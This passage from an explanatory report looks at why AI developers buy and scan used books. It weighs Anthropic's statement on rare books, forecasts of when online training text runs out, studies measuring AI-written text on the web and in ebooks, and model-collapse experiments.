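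The BBC wording is a narrower promise than Sataua's version. Under it, Anthropic could buy a rare book and scan it without cutting the binding, or could destroy one that somebody had given it. Sataua's version rules out both. There is no evidence that Anthropic does either, and the difference may come only from a reporter condensing a sentence. But the BBC wording is a direct quotation, so it is the better guide to what the company promised.

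The phrase "our data acquisition programs" also arguably doesn't cover the companies that sell Anthropic datasets for training Claude. If one of them bought rare books, destroyed them and sold Anthropic the text, the destruction would arguably be part of the supplier's programme. The supplier would be taking a legal risk, since Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because nobody had passed the files on. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by stating that it holds suppliers to the same rule.

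The biggest difficulty is that the statement doesn't define "rare". Derek Walker, an Edinburgh bookseller whom The Next Web quotes from the BBC's report, would not much regret losing one copy of an academic work if 100 were printed and 75 are in libraries. He contrasts that with the only known copy of an eighteenth-century edition. A collector might call both books rare. Anthropic could mean only books like the second, or it could mean any book above a certain price. A price limit would not protect a local history that costs €8 and survives in three copies.

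Anthropic's statement about antiquarian books denies only the most alarming version of the story, in which the last copies of eighteenth-century texts go into shredders. SmarterArticles finds almost no verifiable sourcing for that version and complains that it has become mixed up with the documented destruction of ordinary books. Anthropic has not denied destroying ordinary used books, and the court papers would contradict it if it did. Its statement could also be true without any special effort to protect antiquarian books, because a programme that orders by ISBN will miss nearly every book printed before about 1970, even if nobody checks how many copies of a title are left.

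## How much text is left online and how much books could add

GeekWeek's other explanation for the orders was that developers have used up the text on the internet. Whether that holds depends on how much online text they have left and whether books contain enough to make a difference.

### How the forecasts work

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) appeared in November 2022. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Epoch expected developers to run out of high-quality text around the middle of 2024 and low-quality text between 2032 and 2040. But Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists a Meta model from July 2024 that was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, more than one and a half times the 10 trillion that Epoch had estimated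 for the whole high-quality stock, and later training sets were larger still.

The group rewrote the paper in June 2024. The new calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these out gives about 440 trillion tokens. The group's simulation, which lets each figure vary, gives a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
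2. Much of this is spam, menus and bad writing. Judging by two experiments with filters, the group thinks developers can use 10 to 40 percent of the web's text, once they have removed duplicates, without making a model noticeably worse.
3. A developer can train on the same text more than once. The group counts repetition as multiplying the stock by up to five. The result is an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, though anything from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion is plausible.
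4. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The group averaged this trend with a slower one based on how much computing power developers are likely to have.
5. The text "runs out" in the year when a single training run would use the entire stock. The median year is 2028, and the group gives an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

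The last step is easy to check, since 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year reaches 300 trillion in just under four years. "Running out" is a slightly misleading phrase, because training doesn't use text up. A developer that reached the limit could train its next model on the same 300 trillion tokens, but it couldn't make the dataset any larger.

The date depends partly on how companies train their models. Many developers "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than would make the best use of the computing power, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In their account of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) calculate that modest overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 and extreme overtraining to 2025.

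The forecasters also give two reasons for moving the date when good text would run out from 2024 to 2028. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and a 2023 study found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers. The 2022 version had assumed that good text was about half web text and half curated material, which is limited. Counting filtered web pages as good text by themselves made the estimated stock five times larger. This makes the forecast harder to use as an explanation for the book orders, because the later date rests partly on the view that developers could do without books.

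The evidence on repetition comes mainly from Muennighoff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still treats this as the standard result and adds that the benefit falls off rapidly after four passes. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports a less encouraging comparison between two 8-billion-parameter models, both trained on the same 10 billion tokens of documents. One model was trained on four passes over the documents. The other was trained on a single pass, with enough machine-written reasoning added to match the total length. The first model levelled off while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. The test didn't include a model trained on 40 billion tokens of new human text, so it doesn't show how much worse repeated text is than new text.

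### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The latest revision is in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025. It estimates that the stock of public human text is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same range as before, and that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year. The report forecasts that "data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might."

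Other recent papers repeat the warning, but they often rely on earlier work for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites Villalobos and colleagues, among others, for the claim that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the computing power for training grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the statistics of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. These papers support the view that demand is growing faster than supply, but they don't provide a second measurement of how much text is left.

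A more independent estimate comes from Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post that adds up nearly every kind of text in existence. Its rough estimate is that the web holds 60 trillion to 160 trillion high-quality tokens. Epoch's figures imply 51 trillion to 204 trillion after filtering and before repetition, so the two estimates agree fairly well. The blogger calls the reasoning behind the blog post's range "extremely crude", so the agreement may be partly luck.

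Published training-set sizes are much lower than the forecast implied. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so at 2.7-fold growth a year, the largest sets should have reached about 110 trillion by April 2026. Tramel's list of models that anyone can download gives 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 and 28.5 trillion for the Chinese model GLM-5 in February 2026. ForkLog reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4, also Chinese, used more than 32 trillion. In July, Willison noted 45 trillion for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, but that total includes images, audio and video.

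Either growth has slowed, or the biggest training sets belong to companies that don't publish the size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about their leading models, so they may be much closer to the limit. But 45 trillion tokens is less than a sixth of Epoch's central estimate, and no public figures show that anyone has used all the text online.

Computing power gives another rough check on the 2024 forecast, which has text running out when a training run takes about 5×10²⁸ arithmetic operations. The largest run that Epoch AI names among its key findings is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶, a hundredth of that. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the limit in the first half of 2028, almost exactly when the paper predicted. This assumes developers keep using the extra computing power to train on more text, and many now use much of it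 in other ways.

### Text, good text and lawful text

People who say text is running out can mean very different shortages, and books help with some much more than others.

Epoch's forecast leaves out a large amount of private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024 alone. Educating Silicon puts the world's stored email at about 1,200 trillion tokens and its stored instant messages at 650 trillion. Nearly all of this text is private. Epoch excludes it because using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it and because competing companies hold different parts of it.

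Good text is scarcer, particularly in some subjects and languages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medicine as the hardest to find. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the web's content and that Beijing has a plan for 2028 to build national datasets. The shortage of Chinese text doesn't seem to explain 2077AI's request to Dutch dealers, though, since the company mainly wanted English books.

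Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Institutional Books 1.0* that a few million tokens can make an important difference to a model in a language with little text online. A few million tokens is about 15 or 20 library volumes. The South African dealer who sold Afrikaans poetry and local histories may have supplied more useful text per book than a shop that sold English textbooks.

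Buying books makes the most obvious sense when a developer needs lawful text, even if it already has more text than it can use. Pirate libraries hold about 31 million books, or 3.9 trillion tokens by Educating Silicon's count, and a developer can download them in weeks. When Anthropic bought a title it already held as a pirated file, it gained a version it could defend in court but no new text.

Text from out-of-copyright books can also come with restrictions on its use. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe a collection of nearly a million public-domain volumes whose text Harvard's library released in 2025. The initial terms allowed only noncommercial use.

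Some text is available but expensive to collect. Anyone can download American federal court filings, which Educating Silicon estimates contain 2.7 trillion tokens, but the courts charge 10 cents a page. Downloading them all would cost about $1 billion, or roughly $370 per million tokens. If Anthropic paid $10 to $45 for each book, including scanning, its text cost about $40 to $375 per million tokens, depending on how long the books were. Paying people to write new text would cost far more than buying used books. Villalobos and colleagues consider the option of paying ten million people to type for a year, which would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or more than $2,000 per million tokens.

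### What developers can use instead

Even if public human text does run out, developers have several ways to carry on.

Synthetic text may be the most important other source of training data. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and by Tramel's count 5.5 trillion of them were synthetic or came from web pages that a model had rewritten. Arcee's Trinity Large used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Meta, by contrast, said it used no text from other models in the main training of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. A year of output at that rate would be 36.5 trillion tokens, about as much as the largest published training sets. Whether synthetic text harms a model depends on how developers select and mix it.

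Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, needs even less human writing. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer software can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimates that this stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of human-written tokens and led to trillions of generated ones. Tens of millions of tokens would fit in a few hundred books. The method works best when answers are easy to check, so it may improve a model's knowledge of regional history less than its mathematics.

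Developers can also license archives. News organisations, academic publishers and the discussion site Reddit have signed agreements with AI companies. These agreements give developers more text they can use lawfully, but much of it was already on the web, so they add less to the total than one might expect from the number of deals.

Images, audio and video are harder to count because there is no obvious way to convert them into an equivalent amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues treat an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. They thought this would not be enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* suggests that other media could triple the available data, while its *AI in 2030* suggests they could increase it tenfold or more. These estimates differ so much that neither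 should be given much weight. Speech is easier to count because software can transcribe it. Educating Silicon estimates that transcripts of YouTube would contain 7 trillion tokens and transcripts of every podcast 0.75 trillion.

Finally, developers can train models to learn more from the text they already have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested changes to the training method using only 200 million tokens, about as much text as 800 library volumes. It estimates that its best recipe could match the standard one with about a fifth of the text. The gain may shrink in larger models, but if even half of it remained, it would do more for the supply than adding all the books in the world.

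### What 3 million books would add

The most widely repeated figure for the purchases, 3 million books, is one dealer's estimate. Converting it to tokens requires the average length of a book.

Harvard's collection is the best public source because Cargnelutti and colleagues counted its tokens. The 983,004 released volumes contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each. The paper also gives a lower average of about 231,000 for the full collection, but that includes some 71,000 catalogue entries with no text. The count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Totals for the full collection ranged from 248 billion to 311 billion across five models' tokenizers.

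At 246,000 tokens per volume, 3 million books contain about 0.74 trillion tokens, roughly as many as all podcasts combined. That is 2.3 percent of the 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek V4.

The true figure is probably lower, because Harvard's volumes are long. They average nearly 400 scanned pages and include bound periodicals and many thick legal and scholarly works. At least 60 percent of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. A modern 90,000-word book has only about 120,000 tokens. At that length, 3 million books would contain 0.36 trillion tokens, or 1.1 percent of DeepSeek's total. The dealers' orders included both academic works and slim local histories, so their average length may fall between that of Harvard's volumes and 120,000 tokens.

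However, dividing by 32 trillion may understate the books' contribution, because training totals can include repeats, synthetic text and near-identical web pages. FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered English web text, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon reports that removing every duplicate would leave 3 trillion to 4 trillion. Three million books of Harvard's length would add about a fifth to that. Books repeat one another much less. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that under 4 percent of Harvard's volumes were near-copies of others.

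Books can be a worthwhile addition to a training set, but they hardly affect the date when text runs out. If a developer trained on all 3 million books five times, as many as Epoch allows for web text, the effective stock would rise from 300 trillion tokens to about 302–304 trillion. With training sets growing 2.7-fold a year, that would postpone the date by two to five days.

### Every book ever printed

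Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million distinct books, a figure Anthropic's planners later used. Educating Silicon adds as many as 4 million titles a year since then, including self-published ones, for a total of about 180 million by 2024. At 120,000 tokens each, these books contain about 22 trillion tokens, less than DeepSeek V4's training set. At the average length of Harvard's books, they would contain 44 trillion, which is more than that training set.

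A good part of this is already digital. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned 40 million books, and the pirate libraries hold 31 million, mostly recent e-books. Nobody knows how far the two collections overlap. If they don't overlap, they contain 71 million books, or 39 percent of 180 million. If Google has scanned every pirated book, the share is 22 percent. Neither figure includes publishers' own files, which cover most recent titles, so the digitised share is probably higher.

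The table starts from 180 million titles, 120,000 tokens a book and no overlap, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Books not yet digitised | Tokens in them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 109 million | 13 trillion |
| Harvard's average length, 246,000 tokens | 109 million | 27 trillion |
| 130 million titles instead of 180 million | 59 million | 7 trillion |
| Complete overlap between Google and the pirate libraries | 140 million | 17 trillion |
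| A developer that can use neither collection | 180 million | 22 trillion |

The assumed length of a book affects the estimate most, since it doubles the total. The number of titles matters almost as much and is more doubtful than the other assumptions. Nearly all the titles added since 2010, especially the self-published ones, would have come from digital files, so the row with 130 million titles is probably the most realistic for books that exist only on paper. The overlap between the collections changes the result by less than a third.

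The last row shows why a particular company may not have access to a book that is "already digitised". Google has its own scans, but most of its competitors don't, and Anthropic's settlement gives them good reason to avoid the pirate libraries. A 1995 novel that exists as a file in three places may be as unavailable to them as one that nobody ever scanned.

Even 27 trillion tokens, the largest figure for undigitised books, would postpone Epoch's date by only four or five months if a developer trained on them all five times. The 7 trillion in the most realistic row would postpone it by about six weeks. No developer could get that many books anyway, because ordering by ISBN misses most books from before 1970, and many titles survive only in libraries, with no copy for sale. Scanning would also be slow. At full speed, Amazon's Las Vegas site could scan about two million books a year, or 0.24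 trillion tokens at 120,000 tokens per book. At that rate it would need more than 130 years to produce as much text as DeepSeek V4 was trained on.

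## How much AI-written text there is on the web and in print

The other reason GeekWeek gave for the book orders was that AI output has contaminated online text. This is a good reason to buy old books only if AI-written text is common in what a developer could collect today and rare in old print, and if old print has some advantage over other text from before 2022. Studies have measured shares of AI-written text ranging from 9 percent for newspaper articles to 89 percent for biomedical papers, partly because the studies count different things.

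### All web pages and new web pages

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers the web as a whole. It sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in Common Crawl, the free web archive, taken from January 2019 to August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, it estimates that about 24 percent of the pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

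The estimate varies widely by type of site. It is 29.5 percent for .com pages but only about 6 percent for .edu and .gov pages. Sites with the fewest important links are at 27.5 percent, and the most heavily linked ones are at 11.6 percent. A developer that favours universities, governments and well-known sites will therefore collect much less AI text than one that takes everything.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in 10 percent of 10,000 English pages from the same archive in July 2026, much lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33 percent for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used Open Pangram, a free detector from a company that also sells detection software. Bestvater and colleagues didn't adjust for AI pages that the detector misses, but adjusting at the other team's rates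 would raise their figure only to about 13 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, and they seem to have used a more sensitive setting, since the detector flagged 4.5 percent of their English-only pages from before 2022. The comparable figure in Pew's methodology is about 1 percent.

Both totals include pages that have been online for many years. A developer deciding what to collect next is more interested in new pages, where AI text is more common. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

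Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached almost the same figure by a different method. They took monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. In their own tests, the detector made no mistakes on passages longer than 50 words.

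The highest estimate for the web comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and list-style pieces published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and found that AI had written most of the text in about half of new articles since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed 0.1 to 2 percent of the articles that Graphite had generated as a test. An earlier version of the study relied on one detector, Surfer, whose false positive rate was 4.2 percent, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The earlier version's estimates were 3.3 points higher on average.

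The AI-written share of new articles, as measured by Graphite, has been flat for more than a year, but the share for the whole web can keep rising as new pages join old ones. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

### Scientific papers, newspapers and self-published books

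The 89 percent figure is for full papers in December 2025, with a standard error of 3 points, and comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). The researchers tracked 379 words that models overuse across 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025, rather than classifying individual papers. For example, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 percent predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend. AI could only have added the word to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so it must have been used on at least 17/67 of them, or 25 percent. Combining many such words gives a higher minimum, which the researchers treat as their estimate.

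A little AI editing anywhere in a paper can be enough for it to count, so the figure doesn't mean that models wrote nine papers in ten. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. The 2025 estimate for mainly English-speaking countries was about half that for other countries, which suggests that many authors use AI to polish their English.

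Earlier estimates were far lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reviewed the literature and estimated that about 10 percent of papers published in 2024 were LLM-assisted, while Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 52 percent for full papers. They argue that many earlier methods could only give a minimum. Their own method assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but people may be picking up chatbot words from what they read. Still, publishers' surveys find that most researchers now use AI for writing.

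Newspapers contain much less AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram's detector on 186,507 online articles that 1,528 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated, but only 1.7 percent of those from papers with a circulation above 100,000. It had a false positive rate of 0.08 percent in an earlier independent test, and a second detector agreed with it on 88 percent of a balanced set of 1,000 articles.

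For books, the measured share of AI text depends on whether anyone buys them. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used the detector Pangram to test 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon ebooks. The share with AI text was close to zero from 2020 to 2022 and passed 60 percent during 2025. The number of new English ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month to more than 300,000. If AI accounts for all of that growth, it accounts for about two-thirds of new titles at the peak, which is similar to the Pangram result.

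In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues scanned the full text of 14,419 self-published novels from January 2023 to March 2026. They found that AI text made up more than a quarter of the book in 20 percent of the novels and a smaller share in another 17 percent. Their sample left out books with practically no sales, which probably explains much of the difference. Pangram reported a false positive rate of 0.04 percent and a false negative rate of 0.14 percent for the version of its detector they used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced.

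These are ebooks, mostly self-published, and none of the studies sampled new printed books from ordinary publishers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ISBNs fell from 2.74 million to 2.37 million in 2024. There is therefore less reason to avoid recent print than recent web pages, except perhaps for academic books. If most biomedical researchers use AI on their papers, many probably use it on their books too. A 2022 cutoff would make more sense for the academic titles on 2077AI's list than for novels from a large publisher.

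Most of these estimates also depend on software from one company, Pangram. Its employees helped write the newspaper study, and it gave the researchers behind three others access to its detector or a grant to use it. The word counts in biomedical papers and the growth in ebook releases are useful partly because they don't rely on Pangram's detector.

### How detector errors distort an estimate

In the study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English test passages and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. If models wrote 500 of 10,000 English web pages, at those rates it would flag about 362 of the AI pages and 428 of the 9,500 human ones. The flagged share would be 7.9 percent, compared with a true share of 5 percent, and people would have written more than half of the flagged pages.

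Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. If q is the flagged share, s the share of AI pages the detector catches and f the share of human pages it flags, the true share is (q − f) / (s − f). Here that is (0.079 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 5 percent. But an error in f can change the result substantially. Visokay and colleagues had set the detector to flag 1 percent of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5 percent of human text on real pages. Using 1 percent in the formula would give 9.7 percent, almost twice the true share.

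The table applies the same error rates to other samples.

| True AI share | Flagged share | Share of flagged pages that people wrote | AI share of the pages left after removing flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 86% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 54% | 1.5% |
| 14% | 14.0% | 28% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 24.9% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 6% | 22% |

False positives distort the estimate most when AI text is rare. When more than about 14 percent of pages are AI-written, the AI pages the detector misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags, so the raw figure is too low.

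Error rates also vary by type of page. Open Pangram flagged as AI-written 28.5 percent of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language. The researchers suspect that website templates cause these errors. They also used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but it did barely better than chance on real web pages, so their estimate relies mainly on Open Pangram.

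Even a tiny error rate can matter for a long book. If Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.04 percent applies separately to each passage, about 11 percent of entirely human-written novels with 300 passages would contain at least one false flag. These errors could account for nearly half of the novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found only a little AI text, but they would hardly affect the group with substantial AI text.

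The last column matters to a developer that wants human-written text from recent web pages. Filtering with Open Pangram would still leave a lot of AI writing. At the error rates Graphite measured for Pangram's commercial detector, filtering a collection that is half AI-written would leave about 1.4 percent AI text and lose under 2 percent of the human articles. If those rates also held for edited text, filtering might be much cheaper than buying and scanning books.

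### Is print from before 2022 clean?

ISBNdb guaranteed on its sales pages that old printed books contain no AI-generated text. This is nearly true of chatbot text, but software was producing books long before ChatGPT. In the 2000s Philip Parker, a business school professor, used templates and databases to generate more than 200,000 titles, many of them market reports on very narrow products. In 2019 Springer Nature, an academic publisher, published a machine-generated survey of research on lithium-ion batteries. Parker's titles would be only about 0.1 percent of all books, but a buyer who orders obscure titles by ISBN is more likely than most to come across them.

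Machine translation is harder to spot. Free online translation was already fairly fluent by the late 2010s, and a small publisher could have used it without telling readers. A detector would probably miss it. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 newspaper articles into 12 languages, the translations received lower AI scores than the English versions. The detector generally still labelled human-written articles as human after they were translated, even though a model had generated every word of the new text.

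Publication dates can also mislead. A print-on-demand copy made in 2026 may show only the original date of 1998. The text is usually the same, but the publisher may have replaced the file or added a new introduction. Self-publishers can print any year. A buyer who sorts by ISBN relies on the date in a database, which may describe a different printing. A strict cutoff would also wrongly reject a 2024 reprint of a novel from 1890.

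Scanning also adds errors. If text recognition gets 99.5 percent of characters right, the scan of a 300-page book with 2,000 characters a page will contain 3,000 mistakes. Some newer recognition programs are language models, and where the print is faint they may fill in a plausible word that isn't on the page. This could add a small amount of AI text to books that developers bought to avoid it.

An early publication date also doesn't rule out human error. A medical textbook from 1975 will probably list stress and acid as the causes of stomach ulcers, because doctors did not yet know that a bacterium causes most of them. The Irish savings guide in the Galway order describes a scheme that closed to new savers in 2002. Books like these may still be good examples of prose, or of what people believed at the time, if the developer keeps track of their dates.

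### The comparison with old steel

People who value text from before 2022 often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and from 1945 nuclear explosions left traces of radioactive material in the air, some of which ended up in new steel. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older metal, including steel from German warships sunk off Orkney in 1919.

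The comparison with steel made before nuclear testing holds in one respect, because a date can be evidence of purity for both steel and text. A date may even be more useful for text, since an instrument can measure the radioactivity of a steel plate, but software can only estimate whether a model wrote a paragraph. However, fallout reached every steelworks, while people are still writing new text without AI. Radioactivity in the air also fell after countries stopped most above-ground tests, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most instruments, whereas the share of AI text on the web is still rising.

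The comparison with old steel is least helpful for explaining the book orders. Anyone who wants old steel has to obtain the metal itself, and each piece can go into only one instrument, but people can copy old text without limit. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website about "low-background" content. The sources it listed included an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, both of which are free to download.

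### Archived web pages

Web pages that Common Crawl saved before 2022 are about as free of modern AI text as books of the same age, and they are already digital. This is the main difficulty with the idea that companies buy used books to avoid AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's newest commercial AI-text detector on 20,100 pages from 30 snapshots before 2022, and it flagged two. The detector may have missed some AI text, since Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version missed text from two older OpenAI models, and some people were already posting GPT-2 and GPT-3 output before 2022. But books from 2020 and 2021 could contain such text too.

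The archive is also large. An average snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. At Epoch AI's average of about 1,750 tokens a page, that is 2.8 trillion tokens, roughly four to eight times as much as 3 million books contain. Keeping only the best 10 to 40 percent would leave 0.3 to 1.1 trillion tokens, similar to the books, and other old snapshots contain more pages. So a developer that only wanted text from before 2022 could download it instead of cutting up books.

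One reply is that web dates are less certain than printed ones. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in Pew Research Center's samples had a publication date in their code, and a page can still show an old date after someone has rewritten it with AI. This is a problem for pages collected today but not for old snapshots, because text that Common Crawl saved in 2019 existed in 2019, whatever date the page shows. The snapshot date is arguably better evidence of a text's age than the year printed in a print-on-demand book.

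One argument for training on books is that they contain text that web archives lack. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token collection of web text. Such phrases covered about 37 percent of the text in 200 self-published bestsellers with no detected AI writing. Books evidently use a lot of wording that rarely reaches the web. The test measured phrasing in novels, though, so it gives little evidence about whether other books, such as local histories, contain facts missing from the web. It also used books that Google had already digitised, so it doesn't show that the wording survives only on paper.

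Avoiding AI text makes more sense as a motive for buying books if the developer already has the old web archives and wants to add to them. It can then collect new web pages, of which perhaps a third to a half contain AI text, or buy books it doesn't have, of which almost none do. But a 2015 ebook is as free of AI text as a 2015 paperback, so a developer that buys the paperback and cuts it up must have some other reason for choosing print, such as price, availability or the legal position of a copy it owns.

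## What experiments show about training on AI-written text

Whether a developer should pay to avoid AI-written text depends on how much that text harms the models trained on it. Much of the worry comes from a paper on model collapse that *Nature* published in July 2024. Later experiments found that the damage depends heavily on what happens to the original human text, and in several of them AI-written text made models better.

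### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate a dataset for the model after it, and so on for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

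The researchers scored each generation on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average error per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the original articles and 34 afterwards. When later generations trained only on machine-written text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 percent of the original articles each time, the models got only slightly worse. Those models also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles were not the only difference.

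One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model's continuation was already poor, since it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. By the fifth generation the text had turned into a list of languages, and by the ninth into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To check whether repetition alone explained the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised the models for repeating themselves, and perplexity was about twice as high as in the original experiment.

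Later generations started from a model that had already learned the real articles, which probably made the decline look milder. Generating the text with beam search probably had the opposite effect, because this method looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unusual wording before the next model trains on the text.

The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare words and facts, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original text. It names three causes: a finite sample misses things, a model may be too simple to represent the text, and the training procedure has its own biases.

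### Why copies of copies lose variety

The effect of finite samples is easier to see with a bell curve than with a language model. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve whose variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1.

1. Draw M numbers from the curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Its centre is their average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that centre.
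3. The fitted variance comes out slightly too small. The sample's own average lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true centre does, so the distances are too short. On average the new variance is (M−1)/M times the old one.
4. Draw M numbers from the new curve and start again.

After n rounds, the expected variance is ((M−1)/M)ⁿ times the original. With M = 100, each round keeps 99 percent of the variance, and about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, 99 percent remains after 100 rounds.

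Dividing by M−1 instead of M, the standard statistical correction, keeps the expected variance at 1 but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero if the process goes on long enough. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the product of many such factors is tiny in most runs and huge in a few. Those few huge values keep the average at 1. With M = 100, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left after 100 corrected rounds and about 13 percent after 100 uncorrected ones.

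Rare words can disappear in a similar way. If a word is expected to appear once in a sample, there is a 37 percent chance that it doesn't appear at all. If it is expected to appear five times, the chance is under 1 percent. A model that learns only from the sample can't bring a missing word back. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For the bell curve, they find that the spread falls to about zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

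By these numbers, finite samples alone would barely affect common words and facts, because developers train on trillions of tokens and there have been far fewer than 100 generations of chatbots. Rare words and facts are more exposed, because a village name that appears four times in the training set is a small sample however large the set is.

How a model generates text may matter more than sample size. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours probable tokens. They repeatedly trained a small model on machine-written stories. Over ten rounds, its error rose from 1.82 to 2.91 when it sampled according to its own probabilities (temperature 1.0). At 0.3, which strongly favours the most likely tokens, the error reached 9.85.

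### Replacing human text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected mainly that the earlier experiments mostly threw the old data away, whereas on the real internet old pages remain available as new ones arrive. So they compared two procedures. One replaced the previous training set with each round's machine-written text, and the other added that text to all the earlier data.

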